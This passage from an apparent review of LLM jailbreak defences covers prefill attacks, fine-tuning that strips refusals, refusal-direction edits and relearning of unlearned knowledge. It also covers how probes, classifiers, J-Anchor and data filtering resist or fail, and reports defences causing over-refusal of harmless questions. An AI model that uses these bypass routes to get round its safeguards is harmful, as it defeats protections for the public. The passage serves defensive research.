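Consistency training relies on a model usually handling the plain version of a request correctly. If $y$ is the model's own reply to a plain request and $\tilde{x}$ is the same request inside an elaborate prompt, the basic version minimises $-\log P_\theta(y \mid \tilde{x})$, so that the model learns to respond as it would to the plain request. Gautam and colleagues studied methods of this kind using the FAR.AI prefills. The approach can also reduce needless refusals, since a model that answers a harmless question in plain form learns to answer it inside a suspicious-looking prompt too. Consistency training can't correct a mistake the model already makes on the plain request.

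Curriculum training, which Kumar and colleagues applied to preference pairs, changes the order of the examples instead, moving from easier to harder ones.

Fail-closed alignment aims to give the model several independent routes to refusal, so that an attack that blocks one leaves the others working. It reduced the average success rate of prefills from 49.6% to 21.7%, but prefills still succeeded 83.5% to 87.5% of the time on Llama3-8B. A model that resists one kind of internal interference can evidently still be vulnerable to inserted text.

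### How durable the training is

Trained resistance stays in a downloaded model until someone changes the parameters, which takes little effort. Zhang and colleagues tuned their recovery-trained Gemma model for 50 more steps on ordinary, harmless instructions. Its refusal rate with a 100-token prefill then fell from 90% to 10%. A developer adapting the model for customer service could accidentally remove the protection.

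Qi and colleagues propose a partial defence for companies that let customers fine-tune models on the companies' servers. Their modified training objective penalises changes to the model's predictions for the first five tokens of a reply much more heavily than later changes. After tuning on 100 harmful examples, Llama-2-7B-Chat gave harmful answers to 88.9% of requests with the standard objective and 4.6% with the modified one. The model still learned harmless tasks about as well in most tests. But anyone who has the model's weights can use the standard objective instead, or skip tuning and edit out the refusal direction.

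There is also little evidence about prefills written specifically to defeat these defences. GPT-OSS 120B resisted most general prefills in its reasoning stage, but FAR.AI researchers overcame that resistance with a prefill tailored to the model. A low attack success rate on a fixed set of prefills may therefore make the training look more effective than it is.

### Asking the model again partway through

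A model can often still detect that a conversation is harmful when it starts a new turn, even if its reply has stopped showing signs of this. Zhang and colleagues used this finding to build a defence called Any-Depth Alignment, which has two versions and does not change the model's parameters.

In the rethinking version, the software pauses the reply at regular intervals, for example every 100 tokens, and copies the conversation. It adds the marker that opens an assistant's turn to the copy and lets the model write up to 20 tokens. If these contain a refusal, the software shows the refusal and stops the original reply. Otherwise it discards the copy and the reply continues.

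The method makes shallow alignment useful to the defender. Safety tuning has taught the model to refuse at the start of a turn, so the software repeatedly starts a new turn to give it another chance to refuse. At each new start, the model can use the harmful text already in its context as well as the original request.

The second version adds the marker and passes the model's activations there to a linear probe, without waiting for the model to write anything. If the probe detects harm, it stops the reply. The researchers trained the probe on 20,000 harmless and 10,000 harmful conversations, sampling each at many points.

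With a 100-token prefill, Claude Sonnet 4 refused less than 25% of harmful requests. The rethinking version raised the refusal rate to over 95%, even with 500-token prefills. On Gemma-2-9B with 500-token prefills, rethinking led to refusals in 79% to 94% of cases, while the probe did so in at least 99.7%. The probe also did better than rethinking on models that are less likely to refuse, such as a small DeepSeek model, because it only needs the model to recognize harm, not to act on that recognition.

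The probe also worked against elaborate prompts. Across four automated attacks on Gemma-2-9B, the average success rate fell from over 50% to 2%. The software checked every 25 tokens, and an attack counted as failed if any check caught it, so some "failed" attacks may have produced harmful text first. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that a few harmful tokens can get out before a check.

Further tuning did much less damage to the probe than to recovery training. On Gemma-2, the probe still caught over 99% of 100-token prefills after 1,000 steps of tuning on harmless instructions, and about 90% after tuning on harmful examples. The probe is useful to a provider whose customers fine-tune models on its servers, but it does not help with a downloaded model, because the user can run the model without it.

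### Strengthening the refusal signal

J-Anchor, which Yang and colleagues published in November 2026, changes a model's activations while the model reads the prefill and writes its reply. During a prefill, the signal associated with refusal fades faster than the signal associated with harm. J-Anchor records both signals at the marker that opens the assistant's turn, before the inserted text can affect them, and uses these measurements to calculate how strong the refusal signal should be.

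It measures each signal in standard deviations above the average for harmless requests. If neither is high enough at the marker, J-Anchor does nothing for the rest of the conversation. Otherwise it sets a target

$$z^\star = \rho \,\max(z_{\text{refusal}}, z_{\text{harm}})$$

where $\rho$ is 2 or 3, depending on the model. At each token where the refusal signal $z_t$ is too low, it adds enough activity in the refusal direction to make up the difference, $z^\star - z_t$. (The full method does this separately for several refusal directions and many layers.)

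For example, if the refusal signal at the marker is 1, the harm signal is 2 and $\rho$ is 3, the target is 6. If the refusal signal falls to 0.5 during the prefill, J-Anchor raises it by 5.5. The target is six times the model's original refusal signal, so the method also amplifies refusal, though Yang and colleagues describe it as restoring refusal.

When J-Anchor did not use the harm signal, the success rate of 500-token prefills on Qwen3.5-4B rose from no more than 1% to between 9% and 24%. Some harmful requests apparently produce a clear harm signal but only a weak refusal signal, and the harm signal lets J-Anchor respond to those as well.

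In Kwon's experiments, adding a harm signal only after the prefill restored almost no refusals. But when J-Anchor acted only on the tokens after a 500-token prefill, at most 4.8% of attacks on Qwen3.5-4B succeeded. J-Anchor strengthens refusal directly, continues for as long as needed and adjusts its strength, any of which could explain the difference. A model may therefore be able to return to refusing at any point, provided that the push towards refusal is strong enough and in the right direction.

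### The cost in mistaken refusals

A defence that refused everything would stop every attack, so a defence's effect on harmless requests matters as much as its success against harmful ones. Zhang and colleagues reported that on XSTest, a set of harmless questions containing alarming words, the probe wrongly flagged 0.4% of replies from Gemma-2-9B, while the rethinking version wrongly flagged 6.2%.

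Yang and colleagues got very different results when they tested Any-Depth Alignment on other models. Each cell in the table gives the success rate of 500-token prefills on the StrongREJECT requests, then the refusal rate on XSTest, both in percent.

| Defence | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma 4 E4B | Qwen3.5-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.4 / 7.6 | 92.3 / 12.0 | 91.7 / 6.0 |
| Any-Depth Alignment, rethinking | 6.4 / 40.8 | 0.3 / 37.6 | 0.0 / 48.0 |
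| Any-Depth Alignment, probe | 0.3 / 8.4 | 8.9 / 60.4 | 1.3 / 40.8 |
| J-Anchor | 0.3 / 7.6 | 0.0 / 16.0 | 0.0 / 6.4 |

The probe worked as claimed on Llama, but it made the two newer models refuse around half of the harmless questions. Repeated checking raises the chance of a false alarm. If each check had an independent 0.5% chance of a false alarm, a reply with 20 checks would have about a 10% chance of at least one. Repeated checking can't fully explain the refusals, though, since Zhang and colleagues also counted a mistake whenever any check raised an alarm.

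Yang and colleagues had a stake in the comparison and had to set up the rival method themselves, so a less favourable setup might explain some of the gap. The newer models could also represent harm in a way that makes a probe trained on one set of conversations transfer poorly. Until someone else repeats the test, it seems wise to treat the near-zero rate as specific to the models and setup in the original study.

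J-Anchor can also interfere with harmless requests. On a second set of harmless questions, it raised Qwen3.5-4B's refusals from 11.7% to 17.0%. Without the initial check on the request, the same model's accuracy on competition maths fell from 87% to 43%, presumably because J-Anchor kept pushing the model towards refusal while it was solving equations.

Increasing refusal in general can make a model much less useful without making it safer. When the researchers used a cruder method, adding a fixed amount of the refusal direction to every reply from Gemma 4, the model refused 80% of harmless XSTest questions, while 85.6% of short prefills on the StrongREJECT requests still succeeded.

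### Where these checks could fail

J-Anchor works only if the model recognizes the request as harmful before the reply begins. A prefill comes too late to interfere with this, but an elaborate prompt can. Chua and colleagues found that disguising a request as a programming task suppressed both the harm signal and the refusal signal. After such a prompt, J-Anchor might never switch on, and then it wouldn't counter a prefill. The main tests combine prefills with ordinary requests, so they don't cover this case.

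J-Anchor was also less effective on a fourth model, Qwen3-8B, where 11.5% of long prefills still succeeded. The researchers turned off the reasoning stage of both Qwen models, so the results may not apply to models that reason before answering.

Any-Depth Alignment is better suited to stopping elaborate prompts because it checks the reply as well as the request. Its main tests against them use well-known attacks on the underlying model. An attacker who knew about the checks could look for a prompt that also affects the model's judgement at the marker, and resistance to older attacks is little evidence of how hard that would be.

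Both methods require control of the software that runs the model. The probe and J-Anchor also need the model's activations, so a company that builds on someone else's model through an ordinary interface can't add either one itself. Only the rethinking version can work without activations.

### Separate classifiers

Many providers run other models alongside the main one to look for harmful content. An input classifier reads the request and an output classifier reads the reply, usually together with the request. If $c_{\text{in}}$ and $c_{\text{out}}$ are their scores, the system blocks an exchange when

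$$c_{\text{in}}(x) > \tau_{\text{in}} \quad \text{or} \quad c_{\text{out}}(x, y) > \tau_{\text{out}}$$

where $\tau_{\text{in}}$ and $\tau_{\text{out}}$ are thresholds that the provider chooses.

A prefill changes the reply $y$ but not the request $x$, so an input classifier that reads only the request gives the same score with or without the prefill. If it would block the plain request, it also blocks the prefilled one. The classifier is a separate program that does not continue the reply, so the inserted opening does not make it more likely to allow the request.

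An elaborate prompt does change $x$, so the input classifier, like the main model, has to recognize a disguised harmful request. The output classifier provides a second chance to catch it, because a harmful answer usually has to contain the harmful information to be useful, whatever led the model to write it.

Zhang and colleagues tested two openly available classifiers by showing them requests followed by 500 tokens of a harmful answer. Meta's Llama Guard 4 flagged 91% to 95% of these exchanges, depending on the set of requests, and IBM's Granite Guardian 3.3 flagged 96% to 99.6%. Both also flagged some harmless exchanges, at rates that varied by test. Llama Guard flagged 1.3% on XSTest and 13.2% on a test of general knowledge, while Granite Guardian flagged 8.6% and 3.1%. A false-alarm rate from a single test is therefore a poor guide to how often a particular group of users will be wrongly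 flagged.

Even a low false-positive rate can affect many people, because harmful requests are rare. Suppose one request in 10,000 is harmful, and a classifier blocks 95% of harmful requests and 1% of harmless ones. Out of 10,000 requests, it will block about one harmful request and 100 harmless ones, so about 99% of blocked requests are harmless.

Classifiers also take computing power. In the same study, checking a 10,000-token reply with a separate 8-billion-parameter classifier took nearly half a second and 938 megabytes of memory, and both grew with the length of the reply. A probe took about 25 milliseconds and 2 to 3 megabytes at any length, because it reused work the main model had already done. The classifier's delays add up if the provider checks a reply repeatedly while the user reads it.

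Anthropic's best-known system of this kind, Constitutional Classifiers, is trained on examples that language models generate from written rules about permitted and forbidden content. A 2026 successor uses less compute by running a lightweight check on every exchange and a more intensive one only on suspicious exchanges. It also evaluates replies in the context of the conversation, which helps when a reply looks harmless on its own.

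Claude Opus 5.5 has one classifier for cybersecurity and another for biology. When either blocks a request, Anthropic returns a notice that names the policy area, and the developer can have the request sent automatically to another model. A student with a harmless biology question may then get a weaker answer instead of none. The blocked request still counts towards the developer's usage limits.

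Testers and the public can keep adapting their attacks on the classifiers in live commercial services. Experts have found ways past safeguards that include classifiers, often after hours of work. These results are more informative than a score on a fixed set of attacks, though they are usually for the whole system, so readers can't tell how much of the resistance comes from the classifiers.

Someone who runs an open-weight model can leave the classifiers off. Companies that host such models for others can still run the classifiers, and their customers then face the same checks as customers of a closed model.

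## What the workarounds show about safety tuning and base model capabilities

People often conclude from jailbreaks that safety tuning is only a thin layer over a base model. This claim can mean three things. The first is that tuning leaves dangerous knowledge in place, which the evidence strongly supports. The second is that tuning changes little except when the model refuses, which is partly true of safety tuning but false of post-training as a whole. The third is that a tuned model's general good conduct, including its honesty, is superficial. Jailbreaks are poor evidence for this third claim because they mostly test refusals.

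### Why a good answer is better evidence than a bad one

A prefill of a few words doesn't contain the chemistry needed to answer a question, so a model that goes on to give a correct and detailed answer must already have been able to produce one. The same is true of an elaborate prompt that doesn't contain the information. The small losses of accuracy that Zhu and colleagues measured in strong models are therefore good evidence that these models still have the knowledge when they refuse to answer.

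A poor answer is much weaker evidence that the knowledge is gone, because the workaround may have garbled the question or cut off the model's reasoning. GPT-OSS-120B did much worse at maths when a prefill skipped its reasoning than when one kept it, though its mathematical knowledge was the same both times.

Researchers can conclude that a model lacks some knowledge only after serious attempts to elicit it have failed. One useful test is to train the model briefly on the subject. If the model already has the knowledge but its answers don't show it, a few examples should be enough to bring it out, whereas teaching the model a new subject would take more training.

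### Six steps of fine-tuning

Qi and colleagues ran a version of this test on refusal. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful requests paired with harmful answers. Before this fine-tuning, 1.5% of its answers to test requests were harmful. The rate rose to 22.4% after two parameter updates, 76.4% after four and 87.9% after six.

Six updates on 100 examples can't have taught the model everything it needed for a test set that covers 11 kinds of harm, so it must have known most of it already. The training mainly affected how replies begin. The first few tokens had the largest gradients, and the model's predictions changed most there. The effect resembles that of a prefill, except that the user no longer has to supply one.

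This is strong evidence that safety tuning leaves knowledge in place, although the judge scored answers for harmfulness, not correctness. It is weaker evidence about how much tuning had changed, because a behaviour can depend on many parts of a model and still fail when training disrupts one of them.

### The Superficial Alignment Hypothesis

The idea that tuning adds little has a well-known precedent outside safety research. In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) proposed that a model learns almost all of its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and that alignment teaches it which style or format to use with people. They called this the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis. If it is right, a small set of examples should be enough to align a model.

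"LIMA: Less Is More for Alignment" describes a 65-billion-parameter Llama model tuned on 1,000 carefully chosen examples, without reinforcement learning. On 300 test prompts, people rated its response as equal to or better than GPT-4's in 43% of cases. Only 13 of the training examples involved toxic or malicious requests. The model responded safely to 80% of 30 sensitive prompts, but to only six of the ten with malicious intent, and it was more likely to fail when the intent was implicit. It could evidently phrase a refusal but didn't reliably recognize when to refuse.

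*The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* provided more direct evidence later that year. Across 1,000 examples, the tuned model's token was also the base model's top-ranked token at 77.7% of positions, and among its top three at 92.2%. The tokens that changed were mostly stylistic words and safety disclaimers, while factual words mostly stayed the same. The researchers then tested base models without tuning, putting three example exchanges and a set of general instructions before each request. In their evaluation, strong base models prompted this way matched or beat the tuned versions of Mistral 7B and Llama-2 70B.

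The agreement between the models means less than it seems to, because at each position the base model was given the tuned model's reply up to that point, and it might never have started a reply that way itself. Changing a small share of tokens can therefore make a large difference to the whole reply.

### Later tests of the hypothesis

Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, objected that the original experiments mostly measured style. They fine-tuned several families of base model on increasing numbers of examples. About 100 examples were enough to fix most formatting errors, but accuracy on maths, coding and other tasks kept rising roughly as

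$$P \propto D^{1/b}$$

where $P$ is performance, $D$ is the number of examples and $b$ depends on the model and task. If $b$ were 4, for example, 16 times as much data would double the score.

Raghavendra and colleagues also compared two versions of Llama-3 8B, one tuned on the 1,000 LIMA examples and one on 1,000 maths problems. The LIMA version solved 14.7% of test problems and the maths version 46.5%, but a judge model preferred the LIMA version's responses 84.4% of the time and the maths version's 0.24% of the time. This casts doubt on preference ratings as evidence that a model has all the ability it needs. They also found that post-training helped a model learn and use facts from after its pretraining ended. They called the hypothesis "at best, an over-simplification".

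Chen, Perin and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment*, tried to measure how much of tuning is superficial. A model's last layer turns its final activations into a score for each possible next token. They kept everything else in the base model fixed and trained only this layer to imitate the tuned model:

$$\text{scores} = (W_{\text{base}} + \Delta W)\, f_{\text{base}}(x)$$

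Here $f_{\text{base}}(x)$ stands for the base model's final activations, $W_{\text{base}}$ for its original output layer and $\Delta W$ for the change. The table shows the results in percent.

| Model | School maths, correct | Truthful and informative answers | Unsafe replies to harmful requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, base | 3.7 | 34 | 66 |
| Llama-2-7B, new output layer | 14.0 | 66 | 0 |
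| Llama-2-7B, fully tuned | 23.0 | 68 | 0 |
| Llama-2-13B, base | 6.6 | 23 | 80 |
| Llama-2-13B, new output layer | 22.6 | 55 | 0 |
| Llama-2-13B, fully tuned | 32.4 | 71 | 0 |

Changing the output layer reproduced all of the safety gain on these requests but only 53% to 62% of the gain in maths. So refusing plain requests is the part of tuning that best fits the idea of a thin layer over the base model. But a model can pass this test just by changing how it opens its replies, and the researchers did not use prefills. The result therefore doesn't show that a new output layer would give the model whatever resistance to prefills the fully tuned version has.

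The experiment also shows that a model can become more helpful in general without becoming more likely to refuse harmful requests. When Chen and colleagues tuned the 7-billion-parameter base model on the LIMA examples, its rate of unsafe replies rose from 66% to 84%, presumably because it had become better at following all kinds of instructions, including harmful ones.

### Measuring tuning by the information it adds

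Some of this disagreement comes from the vagueness of words like "knowledge" and "superficial". Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, suggest a precise version. They define the complexity of a task $T$, given a model with parameters $\theta$, as the length of the shortest program that uses the model to reach a score of at least $\delta$:

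$$C(T_\delta \mid \theta) = \min_P \{\text{len}(P) : \text{score}_T(P_\theta) \ge \delta\}$$

The program could contain a prompt, some training data or changes to the parameters. The hypothesis is then that a pretrained model needs only a short program to do well on many difficult tasks.

The base models that Vergara-Browne and colleagues tested on school maths scored between 2.6% and 29.6% without help. A program of 4,358 bits (about 545 bytes) raised the 32-billion-parameter Olmo3 model to 72.2%. The base version of SmolLM3 needed about 6.2 gigabytes to reach its best score, but after post-training, a program of about 10,000 bits was enough to get nearly all of the model's performance. The researchers conclude that pretraining makes strong performance possible and post-training makes it much easier to reach. Their program lengths are upper limits, because nobody can prove that a shorter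 program doesn't exist. The models' post-training had also included practice material for the same maths test.

By the same count, a 50-character prefill takes up at most 400 bits in a standard encoding. If it turns a refusal into pages of accurate instructions, nearly all of the information in those pages must have come from the model.

A behaviour can be complex even if it takes little information to produce. Three examples can make a base model act like an assistant because the model has already learned a great deal about how helpful people write. Refusal may take little training for a similar reason.

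### Refusal draws on what the model already understands

The output-layer experiment supports this explanation. The new layer could only use the base model's activations, so those activations must already have distinguished harmful requests from harmless ones. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* adds evidence from replacing activations one layer at a time to see which layers affected refusal. In almost every model the researchers trained, even the first layer contributed, which they interpret as a sign that concepts of harm come from pretraining.

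On this account, the model already recognizes harm before safety tuning, which mostly connects that recognition to a new response. The strength of the connection depends on the training method. The table shows the percentage of 2,000 adversarial prompts that succeeded against Gemma-2-9B in the same study, and the percentage of harmless but alarming-sounding questions that the model refused.

| Training | Adversarial prompts that succeeded | Harmless questions refused |
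|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 59.1 | 0.4 |
| Imitating refusals | 44.2 | 36.0 |
| Imitating refusals with written reasoning | 38.6 | 0.8 |
| Preference training (ORPO) | 3.4 | 31.6 |

Ordinary imitation training did little against adversarial prompts and made the model refuse many harmless questions. Preference training worked far better against attacks but also caused many mistaken refusals. It used a different set of examples, however, because it needed pairs of preferred and rejected responses. No method in the study combined widely distributed refusal, intact general ability and behaviour that small edits could correct.

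Other evidence counts against the view that safety tuning is a uniformly thin layer. Training a model to recover from harmful openings greatly reduces the success of prefills, and some reasoning models resist most prefills without any special defence. Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Surface Alignment*, went further and trained models to refuse with parts of their usual refusal signal missing. They removed the refusal direction at randomly chosen layers and tokens, began some replies with 20 to 25 tokens of a harmful answer, and still required the model to refuse.

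This training reduced attack success rates by about 95% across four model families and six kinds of attack. Brugere and colleagues caution that an attacker can estimate a new refusal direction after the training, and that a low harm score can come from degraded answers. Even so, a model can evidently learn to refuse in more than one way.

None of this makes the knowledge disappear. A model that refuses under every known attack may still contain everything it would need to answer.

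### Good conduct apart from refusal

The claim that a model's good behaviour is a mask goes much further than the claim that its refusals are easy to bypass. After a successful prefill, a model usually remains clear, organised and accurate. These other results of tuning are part of what makes the answer dangerous, since a jailbreak that also destroyed the model's tendency to give correct answers would be much less useful.

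The available measurements suggest that tuning changes some traits more deeply than others. In the experiment by Chen and colleagues, changing the output layer reproduced 94% of the gain in truthfulness for the smaller Llama model but only 67% for the larger one. This narrow test used questions with known answers, so it doesn't measure whether a model would be honest when it could gain from deception. Tests that put "Sure, here is" at the start of a reply don't measure that either.

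"Superficial" can also mean that a trait is easy to add to a model or that it is easy to remove, and each claim needs its own evidence. LIMA and the three-example prompt show that assistant-like behaviour is easy to add, while the six-step experiment shows that refusal is easy to remove. None of these results shows how a tuned model will behave when nobody is trying to change it.

### What reinforcement learning adds

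Most of the evidence for the hypothesis comes from models tuned on example responses or human preferences. Developers now also train models by rewarding correct answers to maths, programming and other problems whose answers can be checked. Researchers disagree about whether this reinforcement learning teaches new abilities or makes a model use existing ones more reliably.

A common test gives the model many tries at each problem and counts how many problems it solves at least once. A small chance per try adds up, as it does with repeated jailbreak attempts. Suppose a base model has a 5% chance on each of two problems, and after training it has a 50% chance on one and no chance on the other. Its single-try score rises from 5% to 25%, but its score with 64 tries falls from 96% to 50% because it can no longer solve the second problem.

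Several experiments have found something similar. In *What Broke & Why* (2026), reinforcement learning raised the single-try score of a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model by 2.1 points but lowered its score with 64 tries from 66.7% to 63.3%. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) looked at 29 school maths problems that a small model got right only after training, and found that the base model solved all of them with 64 tries. However, longer training did bring a modest but real improvement in reasoning.

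Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, tested which tokens account for a trained model's advantage over its base model. They had a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 base model write solutions to 120 competition maths problems, but used the trained model's token wherever the two models' top-ranked tokens differed. These substitutions occurred at only about 4% of positions but recovered 90.5% of the trained model's advantage. Single-try accuracy was 10.0% for the base model, 18.4% with the substitutions and 19.3% for the trained model.

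Part of the gain came from what was in effect a prefill. The trained model habitually began with "Alright", and forcing the base model to start with that one word recovered 35% of the gain. Most of the rest came from later choices. Inserting words like "Wait" according to fixed rules didn't reproduce it, so the trained model must have learned something about when to change course. With 256 tries, the mixture of the two models solved 67.5% of the problems and the trained model 61.4%. (The answers to these problems are whole numbers below 1,000, so some successes over that many tries could be lucky guesses.)

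Other results suggest that reinforcement learning can extend what a model can do. *KARL* (2026) trained a model to search for information over many steps. After three rounds, the trained model's best result from two tries was better than the original model's best from 16. The gap is large, though the original might have caught up with hundreds of tries. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) gave a model a little help from a teacher on problems it always failed. A model can't learn from such problems through ordinary reinforcement learning, because no try earns a reward. With the help, scores at 256 tries improved more consistently than under the ordinary method, although some of the new ability presumably came from the teacher.

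The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) proposes the reasonable compromise that training sharpens what a model can already do and may produce new behaviour near the edge of its abilities. The experiments on small models and maths can't establish how far this applies to the largest systems.

Someone asking for a dangerous procedure usually has no answer key and can't test 256 versions, so an ability that appears once in 256 tries is close to useless to them. Training that makes it appear every second time adds a real risk of misuse, even if the training only selected an ability the base model already had. Refusal in a reasoning model therefore restricts access not only to the base model's abilities but also to those that later training created or made usable.

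### Removing knowledge after training

If refusal leaves dangerous knowledge in place, developers could try to remove it. Unlearning methods do this by training a finished model to perform badly on a chosen subject while keeping its other abilities. One widely tested method, RMU, pushes the model's activations on the unwanted subject towards a random direction.

Unlearned models often do badly on tests of the subject they were meant to forget, but the knowledge tends to come back. *SoK* (2025), a survey, concludes that current methods often suppress knowledge without erasing it, since attacks or even harmless fine-tuning can restore it. In *Beyond Forgetting* (2026), fine-tuning on a small number of relevant examples brought unlearned models back to near their original accuracy, while unrelated examples did not.

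That study also found that training on biology examples restored knowledge of cybersecurity. Those examples can't have taught the model cybersecurity, so the unlearning had probably blocked access to both subjects in a similar way. This is very similar to what happens with refusal.

*Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) offers a partial explanation. Unlearning mostly changes the dominant components of a model's internal representations, and later training easily reverses those changes. Targeting the minor components made the knowledge harder to recover.

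### Leaving knowledge out of the training data

The alternative is to keep the model from learning the subject at all. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, some with documents related to biological threats and some without. They first used a list of keywords to find suspicious documents. In one version, they then used a small classifier to select which of these to remove. Running the classifier took less than 1% of the computing power used for training.

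The strictest filter removed 8.4% of the documents in the main stage of training. The filtered models did no better than chance on questions about the subject when they had to judge each answer option separately. The researchers found no loss in unrelated abilities.

The filtered models also resisted attempts to restore the missing knowledge through 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of relevant text, while earlier safeguards typically failed within a few hundred steps. Harmless fine-tuning had no effect on the filtered models, but it quickly undid circuit breaking, a method that scrambles a finished model's activations on harmful material.

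This contrast is also some of the best evidence that ordinary safety tuning leaves dangerous knowledge in the model. If tuning had removed that knowledge, restoring it should have taken the kind of effort that these filtered models required, but it took Qi and colleagues only six steps.

The protection has limits. The attack took little compute, about 17 hours on two advanced chips. O'Brien and colleagues argue that good training material would be harder to get, since the researchers who built the set of texts and questions used here put its cost at over $200,000. The models were also small, had no chat tuning and were tested only on multiple-choice questions.

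Other studies have found filtering easier to reverse. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) reports that reversing it took relatively few resources in models trained on protein sequences. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, filtered medical documents from the training data of language models with up to a billion parameters. They then measured how much fine-tuning the filtered models needed to predict medical papers as well as an unfiltered model did. They also tried a stronger method, in which every 50 steps of pretraining they took one step that made the model worse at predicting some of the removed documents. The table shows the results for the largest models.

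| Method | Fine-tuning needed (million tokens) | Increase in error on biology questions |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering documents | 0.10 | 0.44 |
| Filtering documents, then unlearning (RMU) | 0.15 | 1.13 |
| Filtering individual tokens | 0.23 | 1.01 |
| Filtering documents and suppressing the subject during pretraining | 2.09 | 0.59 |

Suppression made the knowledge about 20 times harder to restore than filtering alone, and the advantage grew with model size. But restoring it still took only two million tokens, about 0.01% of the pretraining data. The token counts are far below the 300 million in *Deep Ignorance*, probably in part because the tests differ. A model can get better at predicting medical papers by learning their style, which wouldn't help it answer questions about biological threats.

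The last column shows a drawback all these methods share. Biology overlaps with medicine, so a model that knows less medicine also knows less biology. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) notes that dangerous passages often appear in otherwise useful documents, so removing whole documents also discards the useful parts. Developers must also choose the subjects before the most expensive stage of training, and can't easily change the choice later.

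The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes filtering training data as more effective for broad domains of knowledge than for narrower behaviours. Models trained without toxic text have sometimes been easier to jailbreak after safety tuning than models trained with it. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that a model needs some understanding of harmful behaviour to avoid it, but can do without precise technical facts. This explanation fits the evidence that refusal relies on concepts of harm learned in pretraining.

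### When the prompt supplies the information

A model can use a fact given in its prompt even if it never learned that fact in training. To test this, O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers. Models whose training data had been filtered did well when the relevant abstract was in the prompt. Someone could therefore get around filtering by pasting in documents or connecting the model to a search engine.

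Circuit breaking worked better here, because it stopped models from using the information even when it was in the prompt. Combining it with filtering also improved resistance to several other attacks. But no combination withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the text.

How much this weakness matters depends on what the user lacks. A person who can find the right paper already has its facts, so the model adds less than if it had supplied those facts from its training data. It could still explain the paper, connect it with others or help adapt a method.

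The same property could be useful to a company that keeps its model on its own servers. The company could leave sensitive biology out of the model and put it in a separate database that the model would consult only for approved researchers.
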